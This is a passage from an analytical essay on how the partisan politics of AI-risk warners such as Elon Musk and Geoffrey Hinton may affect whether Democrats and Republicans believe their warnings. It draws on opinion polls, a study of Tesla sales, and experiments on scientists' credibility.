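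Musk had said that he mostly voted for Democrats, but in May 2022 he announced that he would vote Republican. He completed his purchase of Twitter that October and asked his followers to elect a Republican Congress in November. He endorsed Donald Trump on July 13, 2024, shortly after a gunman wounded Trump at a rally. From January to May 2025, Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency, the office Trump created to cut federal spending. He and Trump then quarreled in public over a tax and spending bill, and Musk announced his own political party but soon dropped the plan.

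By the 2026 midterm elections, Musk was supporting Republicans again. On October 30, he told his followers that a Democratic sweep in 2028 could mean the end of democracy and told them to vote for Republican senators (Commander, 2026, *Elon Musk warns 2028 Democratic sweep could mean "end of democracy"*).

Musk's warning about AI did not change much as he moved toward the Republicans. He supported SB 1047, which a Democratic legislator wrote, only six weeks after he endorsed Trump. Still, comparing the periods before and after his move is less clean than a controlled experiment. From late 2022 he also argued that training chatbots to be "woke" was itself deadly, which made part of his message partisan in a way it had not been in 2017. In 2023 he founded an AI company, xAI, so his business interests changed at about the same time as his politics. He also changed sides over more than two years,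 so no single date cleanly separates "before" from "after".

### How each party came to see him

NBC News has run the longest series of polls that breaks down opinion of Musk by party. Respondents say whether their feelings about a public figure are positive, neutral or negative. The 2021 and 2025 figures below come from *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025), and the 2024 figures come from an NBC News story, *Elon Musk’s popularity plummets to 6% among Democrats, poll finds*.

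Two other pollsters use different questions. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg* asked respondents for their "overall opinion" of Musk on a scale from very favorable to very unfavorable, with no neutral option. Napolitan News Service's *61% Support Special 5% Tax on Musk* (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether they had "a favorable or an unfavorable opinion" of him.

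| Date | Pollster | Republicans, favorable / unfavorable | Democrats, favorable / unfavorable | Partisan gap in favorable views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | NBC News | 30 / 17 | 21 / 28 | 9 |
| September 2024 | NBC News | 62 / 14 | 6 / 79 | 56 |
| January–February 2025 | Pew Research Center | 73 / 24 | 12 / 85 | 61 |
| March 2025 | NBC News | 75 / 11 | 4 / 92 | 71 |
| June 2026 | Napolitan News Service | 71 / 23 | 16 / 74 | 55 |

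In 2021, about half of each party had no feelings about Musk either way. By March 2025, that was true of only 4% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans. He pushed people who had never thought much about him to take sides, more than he lost one group of admirers and gained another.

Most of the change among Democrats came before Musk had any role in government. The share with negative feelings toward him rose by 64 points between August 2021 and March 2025, and 51 points of that rise came by September 2024. In the NBC polls, negative views of Musk first outnumbered positive ones in November 2022, just after he bought Twitter. If the Trump endorsement is treated as the moment Musk became a Republican speaker, much of the Democratic reaction therefore falls in the "before" period.

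The 2025 quarrel with Trump was a small natural experiment, since it briefly set Musk against the leader of the party he had joined. Most people in both parties kept the opinion of him they already had. The share of Republicans with a very favorable opinion fell from 38% in April to 26% in June, according to Mahoning Matters, but the share with any favorable opinion fell only from 67% to 64%. Among Democrats, very unfavorable views dropped from 74% to 65%. The survey, reported in AP-NORC's *Many hold unfavorable impressions of Musk and Tesla* (2025), was conducted on June 5–9, while the two men were still insulting each other, and a longer quarrel might have changed opinions more.

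Since then Musk has become less popular overall, but the partisan pattern has changed little. Silver Bulletin's *How popular is Elon Musk?*, an average of many polls, put his net rating at −18.6 in March 2026, down from −7.9 a year earlier. Individual polls differ widely (two taken at about the same time put him at −6 and −27), so it is safer to compare results from the same pollster. Napolitan News Service (2025) found that in February 2025, 75% of Republicans viewed Musk favorably and 81% of Democrats viewed him unfavorably. Sixteen months later its figures were 71% and 74%, changes not much larger than the sampling error for groups of a few hundred people.

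Republicans are also less united on Musk than the totals suggest. In Pew's early 2025 survey, 47% of Republicans under 30 had an unfavorable view of him, compared with 16% of those aged 50 and older. Musk may therefore lack the influence of an in-party speaker among young Republicans.

Only 3% of Americans had never heard of Musk in January 2026, according to Pew Research Center (2026), so a lack of name recognition limits the effect of his politics far less than it would for most AI scientists. But a cue works only if people also know the speaker's position on the issue. Musk is famous for cars, rockets, Twitter and his ties to Trump. It is unclear how many Americans know that he has been warning about AI for twelve years, and the favorability polls don't measure this.

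### Worry about AI did not follow his politics

Cue theory predicts that Democrats will discount the danger of AI once they associate it with Musk, a man they dislike, and that Republicans will take it more seriously once he is a political ally. Together, these shifts should leave Republicans more worried about AI than Democrats.

There was no such gap a year before the endorsement. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that in a YouGov survey of 1,001 people in July 2023, three in four Democrats and three in four Republicans believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. If about 400 people from each party took part, the gap has a margin of error of roughly 6 points. The poll is an imperfect baseline because Democrats had already begun to turn against Musk.

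Three years later, the parties were still close, and where they differed, Democrats tended to be more worried. In May and June 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, according to YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more*. The University of Wisconsin–Madison survey found a one-point gap on whether AI is risky for society. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found no gap in concern, whereas Republicans had been more concerned in its surveys earlier in the decade.

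The first prediction therefore fails, at least for Democrats as a whole. They came to strongly dislike Musk but did not become less worried about AI.

Republicans have, if anything, moved away from his position. The annual Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of large companies, found that Democrats had become more skeptical of AI and the AI industry, while Republicans had come to trust most AI companies more. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios (2026). In October 2026, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) also found that Republicans viewed AI more favorably than the public as a whole did.

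These polls don't rule out that Musk has influence. People can trust OpenAI, or use and like AI, and still think it could eventually kill everyone. Republicans also heard a stronger opposing message from Trump, whose administration promoted the AI industry after he returned to the White House in 2025. Musk may have kept some Republicans worried who would otherwise have followed Trump, but the polls can't show this because nobody can observe how Republicans would have felt without him.

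No survey isolates Musk's effect on belief in AI risk. Engagious tested his name only alongside Altman's and Amodei's, and the Existential Risk Observatory's 2022 test of a Musk video had no control group.

### What his politics did to Tesla sales

Researchers have measured the effect of Musk's politics much more precisely on Tesla sales. Gillingham and colleagues estimated how many more Teslas Americans would have bought if Musk had stayed out of partisan politics. They used monthly registrations of new electric cars and hybrids in every US county from March 2020 to April 2025, and measured each county's politics by the Democratic share of its vote in the last two presidential elections.

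The researchers compared Tesla's sales in Democratic and Republican counties, because any change in overall sales after Musk bought Twitter could also have come from Tesla's aging range of cars or from having more competitors. An aging range should put off buyers in both kinds of county, whereas Musk's politics should put off mainly Democrats. If sales fell behind in Democratic counties, Musk was a more likely cause.

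The researchers' first comparison assumed that Tesla purchases in the two kinds of county would have followed parallel trends without the event. The trends were not parallel beforehand, because Democratic counties were pulling steadily ahead until October 2022. The researchers dealt with this in two ways.

One was to measure the trend and see whether it broke. In simplified form, the model for a county in month t is

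Teslas per 10,000 vehicles = county effect + state effect that month + γ × t × D + δ × (t − T) × D

Here D is the county's Democratic share and T is October 2022. The coefficient γ measures how quickly Democratic counties were pulling ahead, and δ measures how much that rate changed afterwards, so the last term applies only to months after T. The researchers then fitted the same model to all other electric cars and hybrids. The table compares an imaginary county where everyone votes Democratic with one where everyone votes Republican.

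| Monthly change in the gap between the two counties, per 10,000 vehicles | Teslas | Other electric cars and hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| Until October 2022 (γ) | +0.147 | +0.171 |
| After October 2022 (γ + δ) | −0.048 | +0.361 |
| Break in the trend (δ) | −0.195 | +0.191 |

A break of 0.195 per month accumulates, so after 30 months the Democratic county would be registering 5.85 fewer Teslas a month per 10,000 vehicles (30 × 0.195) than the old trend implied. Other electric cars and hybrids gained almost exactly as much as Tesla lost, which suggests that Democrats who gave up on a Tesla usually bought something similar from another company.

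The other approach used those rival cars as a comparison group. Within each county, the researchers subtracted sales of other electric cars and hybrids from Tesla sales, then compared Democratic with Republican counties before and after October 2022. The subtraction removes the effect of Democrats' growing enthusiasm for electric cars, which raises both kinds of sales. With this measure, Democratic and Republican counties followed roughly parallel trends before October 2022. Someone who buys a rival car instead of a Tesla counts twice, as one fewer Tesla sale and one more rival sale, so the researchers halved the result.

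Tesla lost an estimated 1.02 million sales between October 2022 and April 2025 under the trend model, and 1.26 million under the other approach. Without these losses, it would have sold 67% to 83% more cars in the United States. The losses grew over time, and their growth seemed to accelerate in late 2024, when Musk was campaigning for Trump. By the first quarter of 2025, monthly sales would have been about 150% higher without them.

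The researchers calculated these totals by assuming that Republicans did not react at all, because the county comparison reveals only the difference between the two parties' reactions. A March 2025 YouGov poll supports this assumption. Among 2024 Democratic voters, 71% said Musk was at least part of the reason they didn't own a Tesla or wouldn't consider one. Among Republican voters, 3% gave him as a reason to own or consider one and 7% as a reason not to. Adjusting for these answers changes the estimate by less than a tenth.

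A survey study by Alexandra Flores and co-authors reached the same conclusion by asking people what they intended to buy. CU Boulder's *Liberals hit the brakes on buying Teslas* (2025) reports that Musk's politics put liberals off without noticeably attracting conservatives. Conservatives were consistently unwilling to buy Teslas or any other electric car, whatever they thought of him. The study covered only one executive and one brand, and it measured intentions rather than purchases. The county data cover actual purchases, so the two studies make up for some of each other's weaknesses.

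The size of the estimate is harder to believe than its direction. Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025) reported that industry analysts were skeptical because Tesla sold only about 671,000 cars in its best year in the United States. The study implies that without Musk's politics it would have averaged between 1.0 and 1.1 million a year. Kenneth Gillingham replied that Tesla could have built that many cars, but this doesn't show that enough people wanted to buy them.

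Something other than Musk could also explain part of the result. If other companies' new electric models appealed more to Democrats than to Republicans for reasons unrelated to him, both of the researchers' methods would wrongly attribute some of those sales to him. The parallel trends before October 2022 make this less likely but can't rule it out for the years afterwards.

### From cars to beliefs

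The Tesla results match Nicholson's experiment, in which a politician's endorsement repelled the other party's voters and had no effect on voters in his own. If belief in AI risk worked the same way, Musk's move would have made Democrats less likely to believe his warning without making Republicans more likely to believe it.

Musk's move into Republican politics probably affects beliefs about AI less than it affects Tesla purchases. A Tesla buyer pays Musk's company tens of thousands of dollars for a car that other people can see. Someone can agree with him about AI privately, without spending money or enriching him. Tesla buyers also know whose company makes the car, whereas people can worry about AI without connecting the worry to Musk.

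The Republican half may not apply to AI either. Conservatives had little interest in electric cars before Musk joined their side, and liking him didn't change that. But three in four of them already saw AI as a possible threat to humanity in 2023. A warning from Musk as a Republican would therefore have met less resistance, but there would also have been fewer people left to convince.

The finding about rival cars probably applies best to AI. Democrats who rejected Teslas mostly did not reject electric cars. The pattern seems similar for space. In a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 74% of Republicans and 32% of Democrats had a favorable view of SpaceX, while 80% of Americans had a favorable view of NASA, according to The American Bazaar. A Democrat who distrusts Musk can hear much the same warning about AI from Hinton and many other people, just as someone who wouldn't buy a Tesla could buy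 an electric Hyundai. This would explain why Democrats stayed worried about AI despite disliking Musk, although nobody has tested the explanation.

Not everyone who turned away from Tesla chose another electric car. Flores and co-authors found that liberals' interest in electric cars of every make also fell somewhat, and linked this to negative views of Musk, according to the abstract quoted in CleanTechnica's *More Democrats Need to Get over Myths & Notice the Benefits* (2025). In California, Gillingham and colleagues found almost no switching from Teslas to other fully electric cars or plug-in hybrids, and concluded that buyers had turned to vehicles such as conventional hybrids. The equivalent for AI might be a Democrat who worries about jobs and chatbots but dismisses extinction as the sort of thing Musk talks about. General survey questions about whether AI is risky would not reveal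 that dismissal.

The Tesla method could be used on beliefs about AI risk if the data existed. Researchers would need surveys that have asked the same question about AI and extinction since before 2022, with results by party. In place of rival cars, they would need answers about another danger that nobody associates with Musk, such as an engineered pandemic. If Democrats' belief in AI risk fell relative to their belief in pandemic risk after October 2022, and Republicans' did not, that would be fairly strong evidence of a Musk effect. The Existential Risk Observatory's surveys come closest, but they began in December 2022, after the Twitter purchase, and have only a few hundred participants each.

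### A warner who builds AI and sues his rivals

Musk, who has moved into Republican politics, both warns about AI and builds it. His company xAI, now part of SpaceX, makes the chatbot Grok. Many people know about his AI work from its failures.

In May 2026, Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) told respondents that Grok had produced and posted at least 1.8 million sexualized pictures of women, many without their consent, and over 23,000 of children. When asked how they felt about this, 34% expressed outrage or disgust, the largest group of answers, and many blamed Musk personally. The reaction crossed the usual political lines. The question left little room for any other response, but the responses do show how Musk can make people more worried about AI without persuading them of anything. A Democrat may think AI is dangerous partly because people like Musk control it.

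If so, dislike of Musk makes his warnings less credible to Democrats but also makes the technology look more threatening to them. These effects could cancel out, leaving a poll to show no change in their overall worry. An experiment would need to measure belief that AI could escape human control separately from trust in the people who run the companies.

People also seem to distrust Musk because he builds AI, not only because of his party. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports an August 2026 poll of more than 1,000 adults aged 18 to 34, in which 70% said they did not trust Musk to act responsibly on AI. The figures were 69% for Altman and 71% for Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Young adults lean Democratic, so if Musk's support for Trump were the main reason for the distrust, he should have done clearly worse than Altman. Their results were nearly the same, which suggests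 that much of the distrust applies to AI executives in general.

Musk's disputes with other AI companies give listeners another reason to be suspicious of him. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and sued the company and Altman in 2024. The case ended in May 2026 on a procedural point, according to Echo Group's *AI Governance Trust Crisis* (2026), so it didn't settle whether his complaints were justified. He had also registered xAI weeks before he signed the pause letter in March 2023. A skeptic of any party could notice that a pause would have held back the leading laboratories while a newcomer caught up.

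Musk's support for SB 1047 is the better example of him speaking against his own interest. The bill would have applied to xAI if its models were large enough, OpenAI opposed it, and its author was a Democrat. The immigration experiment suggests that this kind of surprise makes a speaker more persuasive to his own side. But a post about a California bill probably reached few ordinary Republicans, and Newsom vetoed the bill a month later.

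### Influence on Republican politicians

Musk may matter more to politicians than to voters. He spent about $300 million on Republican candidates in the 2024 election, according to Gillingham and colleagues, and he can talk to senators directly. Cruz is a useful example because he chairs the Senate committee responsible for much of technology policy, and in 2025 he led an unsuccessful attempt to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. He had little political reason to repeat an estimate that makes AI sound like something governments should control, but he did repeat it, and said his reaction to it was "Holy crap".

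If Musk persuades senators and they persuade their voters, his influence would reach the public, including Republicans who dislike him, as a cue from their party without his name attached. A survey experiment comparing a warning from Musk with an anonymous one would not detect this indirect influence, and neither would a poll of his favorability.

The evidence that it happens is weak. Cruz brought up Musk's estimate in the same week that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic, said the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. TMZ reports that Cruz found those remarks "highly disturbing", so Coxon may have influenced Cruz's comment as much as Musk did. Repeating an estimate on television also doesn't show that Cruz has changed how he votes.

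Musk has not made AI a reason to support Republicans. Commander lists the three reasons he gave for electing Republican senators in his post of October 30, 2026: Democrats would make Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia states, legalize everyone living in the country illegally, and enlarge the Supreme Court. He thought this would lead to a one-party state, and wrote that "other reasons are irrelevant compared to this one." The month before, he had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in AI development. A voter who trusted Musk on both subjects would have heard that AI might end humanity, and then that a Senate candidate's position on AI should not affect their vote.

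## Geoffrey Hinton, a scientist whose politics became public

Geoffrey Hinton said that American democracy would be over if Trump won the 2026 midterm elections, according to *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026). Nine days later, Musk wrote that a Democratic sweep could mean the end of democracy. Yet both men have put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%.

People had plenty of reasons to like or dislike Musk before he chose a party. Hinton became famous outside computer science only in 2023, as an expert warning about AI, and most of what made his politics visible came later. If experts lose part of their audience by taking sides, the effect should be easier to isolate in his case than in Musk's, but pollsters have asked about him far less.

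### An expert with no visible party

Hinton began studying AI more than 40 years ago, according to CBS News's *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google*. He worked on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of many small connections, through long periods when most of the field thought they were a dead end. In 2012, he and two of his students at the University of Toronto built an image-recognition program so much better than its rivals that other researchers switched to the same approach. He joined Google the next year. He later won a Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, and today's AI might not exist without his work, according to *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025).

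Hinton resigned from Google in the spring of 2023, at 75. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how his remarks affected the company. He added that Google had behaved responsibly, which made it hard to accuse him of a grudge. He had also given up a vice president's job to criticize a technology he helped invent, and he told interviewers that part of him regretted his life's work.

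A few weeks later, his name topped the list of signatories to the one-sentence statement on extinction risk (Fortune, 2023). When Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024, Confino (2024) introduced him to business readers as the "front man of alarm" in *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man*. An American who had read only these stories would have had no reason to connect Hinton, a British-Canadian who lives in Toronto, with either party.

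His views were not a secret, though. He left the United States for Canada in 1987, partly because he disliked Ronald Reagan's policies and did not want to rely on military funding. In May 2024, he told the BBC that he had advised British officials to consider a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. A Republican who knew both facts would probably have guessed he was on the left, but few people learn such details about a scientist.

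### How his politics became visible

In March 2025, while Musk was cutting federal agencies, Hinton called on the Royal Society, Britain's academy of science, to expel him for the damage he was doing to scientific institutions in the United States. One famous AI warner was now publicly attacking another over Trump's government rather than AI. In November 2025, Hinton discussed AI on stage with Bernie Sanders at Georgetown University. Hinton had recently signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The statement had supporters in both parties, but his appearance with Sanders suggested support from Democrats alone.

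Hinton's remarks in 2026 were more openly partisan. At a conference in New York, he joked that after winning the Nobel Prize he half expected to find it was a dream, and that the consolation would be that Trump's presidency was a dream too. He said he would give up the prize for that, and the audience laughed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, covered the talk for Fortune. In June, Callaway (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton*, interviewed him for Scientific American about the state of American science. Hinton called it dire and blamed Trump for cutting off grants, attacking universities and keeping out foreign students. He also said that "the midterms" gave him optimism.

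In that interview he also accused the government of promoting false views on climate change and vaccines for political reasons. Democrats and Republicans already disagree sharply on both subjects. A Republican who hears a scientist mention them together with the "extraordinary risks" of AI, as Hinton did, may reasonably put all three in the same category.

Hinton's bluntest remarks came in a Guardian interview published on October 13, 2026. He called Trump "a corrupt, senile felon" and said Trump's use of the word "superintelligence" showed that he understood almost nothing about AI, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. In the same interview, he warned that people have only a couple of years to adapt to the "alien beings" they are creating. Eight days later, in the interview with Alpañés, he also warned of a fascist drift in Silicon Valley.

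### The Senate briefing

Hinton took his warning to Congress between the joke in New York and the Guardian interview. Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, first reported that Sanders had invited senators of both parties to a private briefing on September 16, 2026, about what he called the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, lists the speakers at the hour-long briefing as Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was on the program. Hinton spoke to journalists afterwards, as a photograph in KUAR's *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed* (2026) shows.

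It was a good moment to approach Republicans. A day earlier, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their joint AI bill. Solender (2026) attributed this to alarm about the technology in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Two weeks later, bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators would even introduce a joint bill before the election, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

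Hinton's attack on Trump in the Guardian came two weeks after the stall, so it can't have caused it. His earlier remarks probably didn't either, since senators had an election to fight and plenty of other reasons to disagree. His association with progressive politicians may have mattered more. A week after the briefing, Sanders and another progressive, Representative Greg Casar of Texas, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, as PBS News reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A Republican who had attended in good faith could conclude that the scientists had been there to build support for the bill.

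The program suggests that Sanders or his staff wanted to avoid that impression. Cotra could describe the same incident that had impressed conservatives in the Engagious focus groups. Nobody has published a comparison of what Republican and Democratic senators believed before and after they heard it.

### What the press did with the interview

In October 2023, a Fox News article about Hinton's interview with the CBS program *60 Minutes* quoted him at length on machines that could write their own code and escape human control. Jon Schweppe of the American Principles Project, a conservative advocacy group, told the channel that fears about AI were "absolutely justified" and that Congress must act. Two other commentators agreed with parts of the warning but were more concerned about bad actors or job losses. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank,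 thought the risk of a takeover might be overblown because researchers were learning to read what goes on inside AI models. None of the disagreement in the article was about Hinton's politics.

Ten days after the Guardian interview, Duke (2026) wrote about Hinton in *We're Toast*, an article for The New American, the magazine of the far-right John Birch Society. The headline uses the nickname "AI Godfather", as Fox had three years earlier. In the summary, Duke questions Hinton's idea that people should make AI care about them. Duke asks whether being "just" and "nice" to a self-aware machine would ensure its good will, which is a fair objection to the content of Hinton's warning. If conservative writers had decided that Hinton was merely a Trump-hater, a headline in this magazine would be a likely place to see it.

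But these are two articles from very different outlets, and Fox's audience is many times larger. Conservative editors could also react to an attack on Trump by dropping Hinton from their coverage, which would leave no hostile article to find. A simple check would be to count how often Fox and similar outlets quoted him in the months before and after October 13.

Left-leaning outlets led with Hinton's insult of Trump. The headline of Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* (2026) is about Trump, and extinction comes up only in the summary. Yemi (2026) wrote a similar piece for Alternet, *Nobel scientist calls Trump 'senile felon' and spots a troubling flaw*, whose headline leaves out both Hinton's name and AI. It uses the Nobel Prize, which gives his views on AI weight, to lend weight to his opinion of Trump. A month earlier, the summary of Common Dreams'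 *Sanders Sets Briefing on 'Extraordinary Dangers' Posed by Breakneck AI Development* (2026) had introduced Hinton as the man who quit Google to warn about existential risks.

The most prominent attack on Hinton's credibility was nonpartisan. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said on a New York Times podcast in September 2026 that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that the 10 to 20% figure was "not grounded on science", as Constantin reports. Huang exaggerated, but Hinton had said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them, and hospitals still employ radiologists. Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing.

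Then Alpañés quoted him as saying there is a 1% chance that AI will destroy us. The two numbers may refer to different outcomes or periods, but to someone who sees only the headlines, his estimate fell at least tenfold in eight days. This apparent drop gives skeptics in both parties a reason to discount him that they could state without mentioning Trump.

### How many people would notice

No published poll appears to report how many Americans recognize Hinton, or what Democrats and Republicans think of him. Pollsters who ask about people in AI mostly ask about company heads, such as Musk, Altman and Zuckerberg in the August 2026 poll of young adults. Without such figures, no one can tell whether Hinton became less popular among Republicans after October 13, or whether he was popular with them before.

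In 2026, headlines on articles by Duke, Yemi, Lichtenberg, KUAR and Common Dreams all called Geoffrey Hinton the "godfather of AI" or a "Nobel scientist" and left out his name. Editors seldom replace Elon Musk's name with a description in this way. This suggests that journalists did not count on American readers to know who Hinton is, but the evidence is weak because a nickname can also just be catchier than a name.

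The invented numbers used earlier, in which an anonymous warning raises belief by 5 points and an out-party speaker subtracts 6, show how much this matters. Suppose 25% of Republicans recognize Hinton and a fifth of those know what he thinks of Trump. Then 5% know his politics, and his warning raises belief among Republicans by

5 − 0.25 × 0.20 × 6 = 4.7 points

which is almost the full effect. Now suppose the warning reaches them in an article that also quotes the insult. Everyone who reads it learns his politics on the spot, including people who had never heard of him, and the effect becomes 5 − 6 = −1 point. If one in ten Republicans who hear his warning hear it this way, the average is 0.9 × 4.7 + 0.1 × (−1), or about 4.1 points.

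Given these numbers, how an article introduces Hinton matters far more than how famous he is. Nearly all Republicans must never read Common Dreams or Alternet, so they are unlikely to see the insult. But senators, their staff and conservative commentators follow politics closely and probably do know what he said, and ordinary Republicans take many of their cues from them.

### Trust in scientists and in AI scientists

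Most people who hear from "a Nobel Prize-winning AI scientist" can react only to that description. Republicans trust scientists less than Democrats do. In a Pew Research Center survey of October 2024, 88% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists act in the public's best interests. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the figures were 91% and 85%. The gap grew from 6 points to 22 because Republicans' confidence fell much more than Democrats' did. Still, two-thirds of Republicans is a large audience, and a far larger share than that of Democrats who like Musk.

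The parties also disagree about whether scientists should take an active part in policy debates. In the 2024 survey, 67% of Democrats said they should, compared with only 35% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred scientists to stick to establishing the facts. Hinton's calls for regulation could therefore bother some Republicans even if he had never mentioned Trump.

This divide may apply less to AI scientists. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative but less politicized than general and climate science* (Walter et al., 2025, PNAS Nexus) uses national surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center to compare views of scientists in general, climate scientists and AI scientists. The questions covered whether people saw each group as credible, careful, unbiased, willing to correct mistakes and useful to society. Americans thought less of AI scientists than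 of the other two groups, mainly because they doubted that AI scientists were careful enough about unintended consequences. But political views predicted opinions of AI scientists less well than opinions of climate scientists.

This may help Hinton in two ways. Republicans are less likely to dismiss him merely because of his profession than they would be if he studied the climate. He also agrees with the public's main complaint, that AI scientists are reckless, and people who hold that view will find little to object to when one of the most eminent AI scientists shares it and admits to some regret. The second point is a guess, because no survey asks about scientists who criticize AI separately from those who build it.

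*U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 people in October 2025, also reports that Democrats and Republicans differ in how far they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, but gives no figures for the difference. It does sort respondents by what it calls the cultural authority of science, a scale that combines trust in science as a source of knowledge, willingness to let scientists take part in public decisions, and confidence that science and technology benefit society.

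| Cultural authority of science | AI very or extremely risky for society | AI mostly or extremely beneficial for society | Supports research involving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 52.9% | 18.0% | 50.2% |
| Moderate | 44.4% | 22.1% | 58.6% |
| High | 48.4% | 36.6% | 74.9% |

The people who defer least to science are, if anything, the most worried about AI, but the gap between them and those who defer most is small enough to be due to chance. The two groups differ much more in their enthusiasm for AI, partly because the scale that measures deference counts optimism about technology as part of science's authority.

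The people most ready to believe a scientist like Hinton are also the most hopeful about AI, so he has reason to warn them. Those who distrust scientists are often worried already, and might stay just as worried if they thought less of him. However, the survey question covers every kind of AI risk. People may worry about jobs and fake videos for their own reasons but may believe in a risk as remote from daily life as extinction only if an expert tells them about it.

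### When scientists take sides

Two experiments seem to conflict on whether scientific speakers lose credibility when they take a political position. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), Floyd Zhang tested the effects of the journal Nature's 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden. Zhang surveyed 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. Half read about the endorsement, and the other half read about a new visual design for the journal.

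Trump supporters who read about the endorsement trusted Nature much less than those who read about the design. They also trusted scientists in general less, and when Zhang offered articles from several sources on how well COVID-19 vaccines worked, they were more than a third less likely to request Nature's. Biden supporters' trust rose slightly at most, and hardly anyone changed their mind about either candidate. Nicholson's experiment and Tesla's sales followed the same pattern of losses on one side and almost no gains on the other.

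In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), John Kotcher and co-authors found the public much more forgiving. They showed 1,235 Americans one of six versions, assigned at random, of a social media post by an invented climate scientist. In the mildest, he reported a recent finding. In three others, he described the risks of climate change, discussed the pros and cons of different policies, or urged people to act. In the last two, he argued for a specific policy, either limiting carbon dioxide from power plants or building more nuclear plants.

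Only the call for nuclear plants made him less credible. Calling for limits on carbon dioxide did not measurably reduce his credibility, and trust in climate scientists as a group was about the same in all six versions. Around 200 people read each version, so the experiment could have missed a small loss of credibility or trust. But it would probably have detected a drop as large as the one among Trump supporters in Zhang's study if that drop had affected the whole public.

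The most important difference is that the climate scientist took sides on a policy, while Nature took sides on a candidate. People who hear a climate scientist call for less carbon dioxide learn little about him that they had not already assumed, and they can disagree with the policy without feeling that he is against them. Nature's endorsement of Biden showed Trump supporters that the journal was against their candidate. Readers may also expect a journal to stay neutral more than they expect it of one scientist with a social media account. The nuclear result fits this explanation less well, because nuclear power was not a Democratic cause in 2017. Perhaps people thought it was outside a climate scientist's expertise, or simply disliked nuclear plants.

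In a later study, *Politicized Scientists* (2024), Alabrese, Capozza and Garg showed Americans profiles of invented academics whose social media posts leaned left, leaned right or were neutral. Readers found the neutral academics the most credible, and credibility fell as the posts became more political in either direction, especially among readers who disagreed with them. So partisan statements can also make an individual scientist less credible.

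This evidence suggests that Hinton's calls to regulate AI should do little harm to his credibility, but that his attacks on Trump should damage it considerably among Trump supporters who hear of them. These supporters might first respond by ignoring him. Zhang's participants chose not to request Nature's articles on vaccines, and in Zaller's terms they stopped receiving the message before they had a chance to resist it. Zhang did not measure whether they came to doubt the vaccines, so the experiment doesn't establish that a Republican who dismisses Hinton will worry less about AI.

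Zhang's method would work well for studying Hinton. Researchers could show everyone the same short biography and warning, and show a random half what he told the Guardian about Trump as well. Comparing the two halves within each party would measure how learning about his politics changes people's response to his warning. Few participants would have heard of Hinton, but the biography would tell them who he is. The researchers could then offer a choice of articles on AI risk, one of them by Hinton, and count how many people in each half picked his.

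### Yoshua Bengio's quieter approach

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun. Like Hinton, he has warned since 2023 that AI could escape human control. He warns mainly through the International AI Safety Report, which he chairs. Governments agreed to commission the report after a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. About 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) named advisers to it. Around 100 experts wrote the first full edition, published in January 2025, and a second edition followed in February 2026.

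The report describes what researchers know about AI's abilities and risks and where they disagree, without recommending policies. Most Republicans in the Pew survey wanted something similar from scientists. The report also has so many authors from so many countries that no one person's politics can easily discredit it, although readers who distrust international bodies may take the United Nations' involvement as a political cue.

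Bengio takes public positions on AI policy. He signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, testified in July 2023 before a Senate subcommittee led by Blumenthal and Hawley, and, like Hinton and Musk, supported SB 1047 in California. But these positions are all about AI, and that kind of advocacy did little harm to the scientist's credibility in Kotcher's experiment. Bengio is also not known for attacking American politicians.

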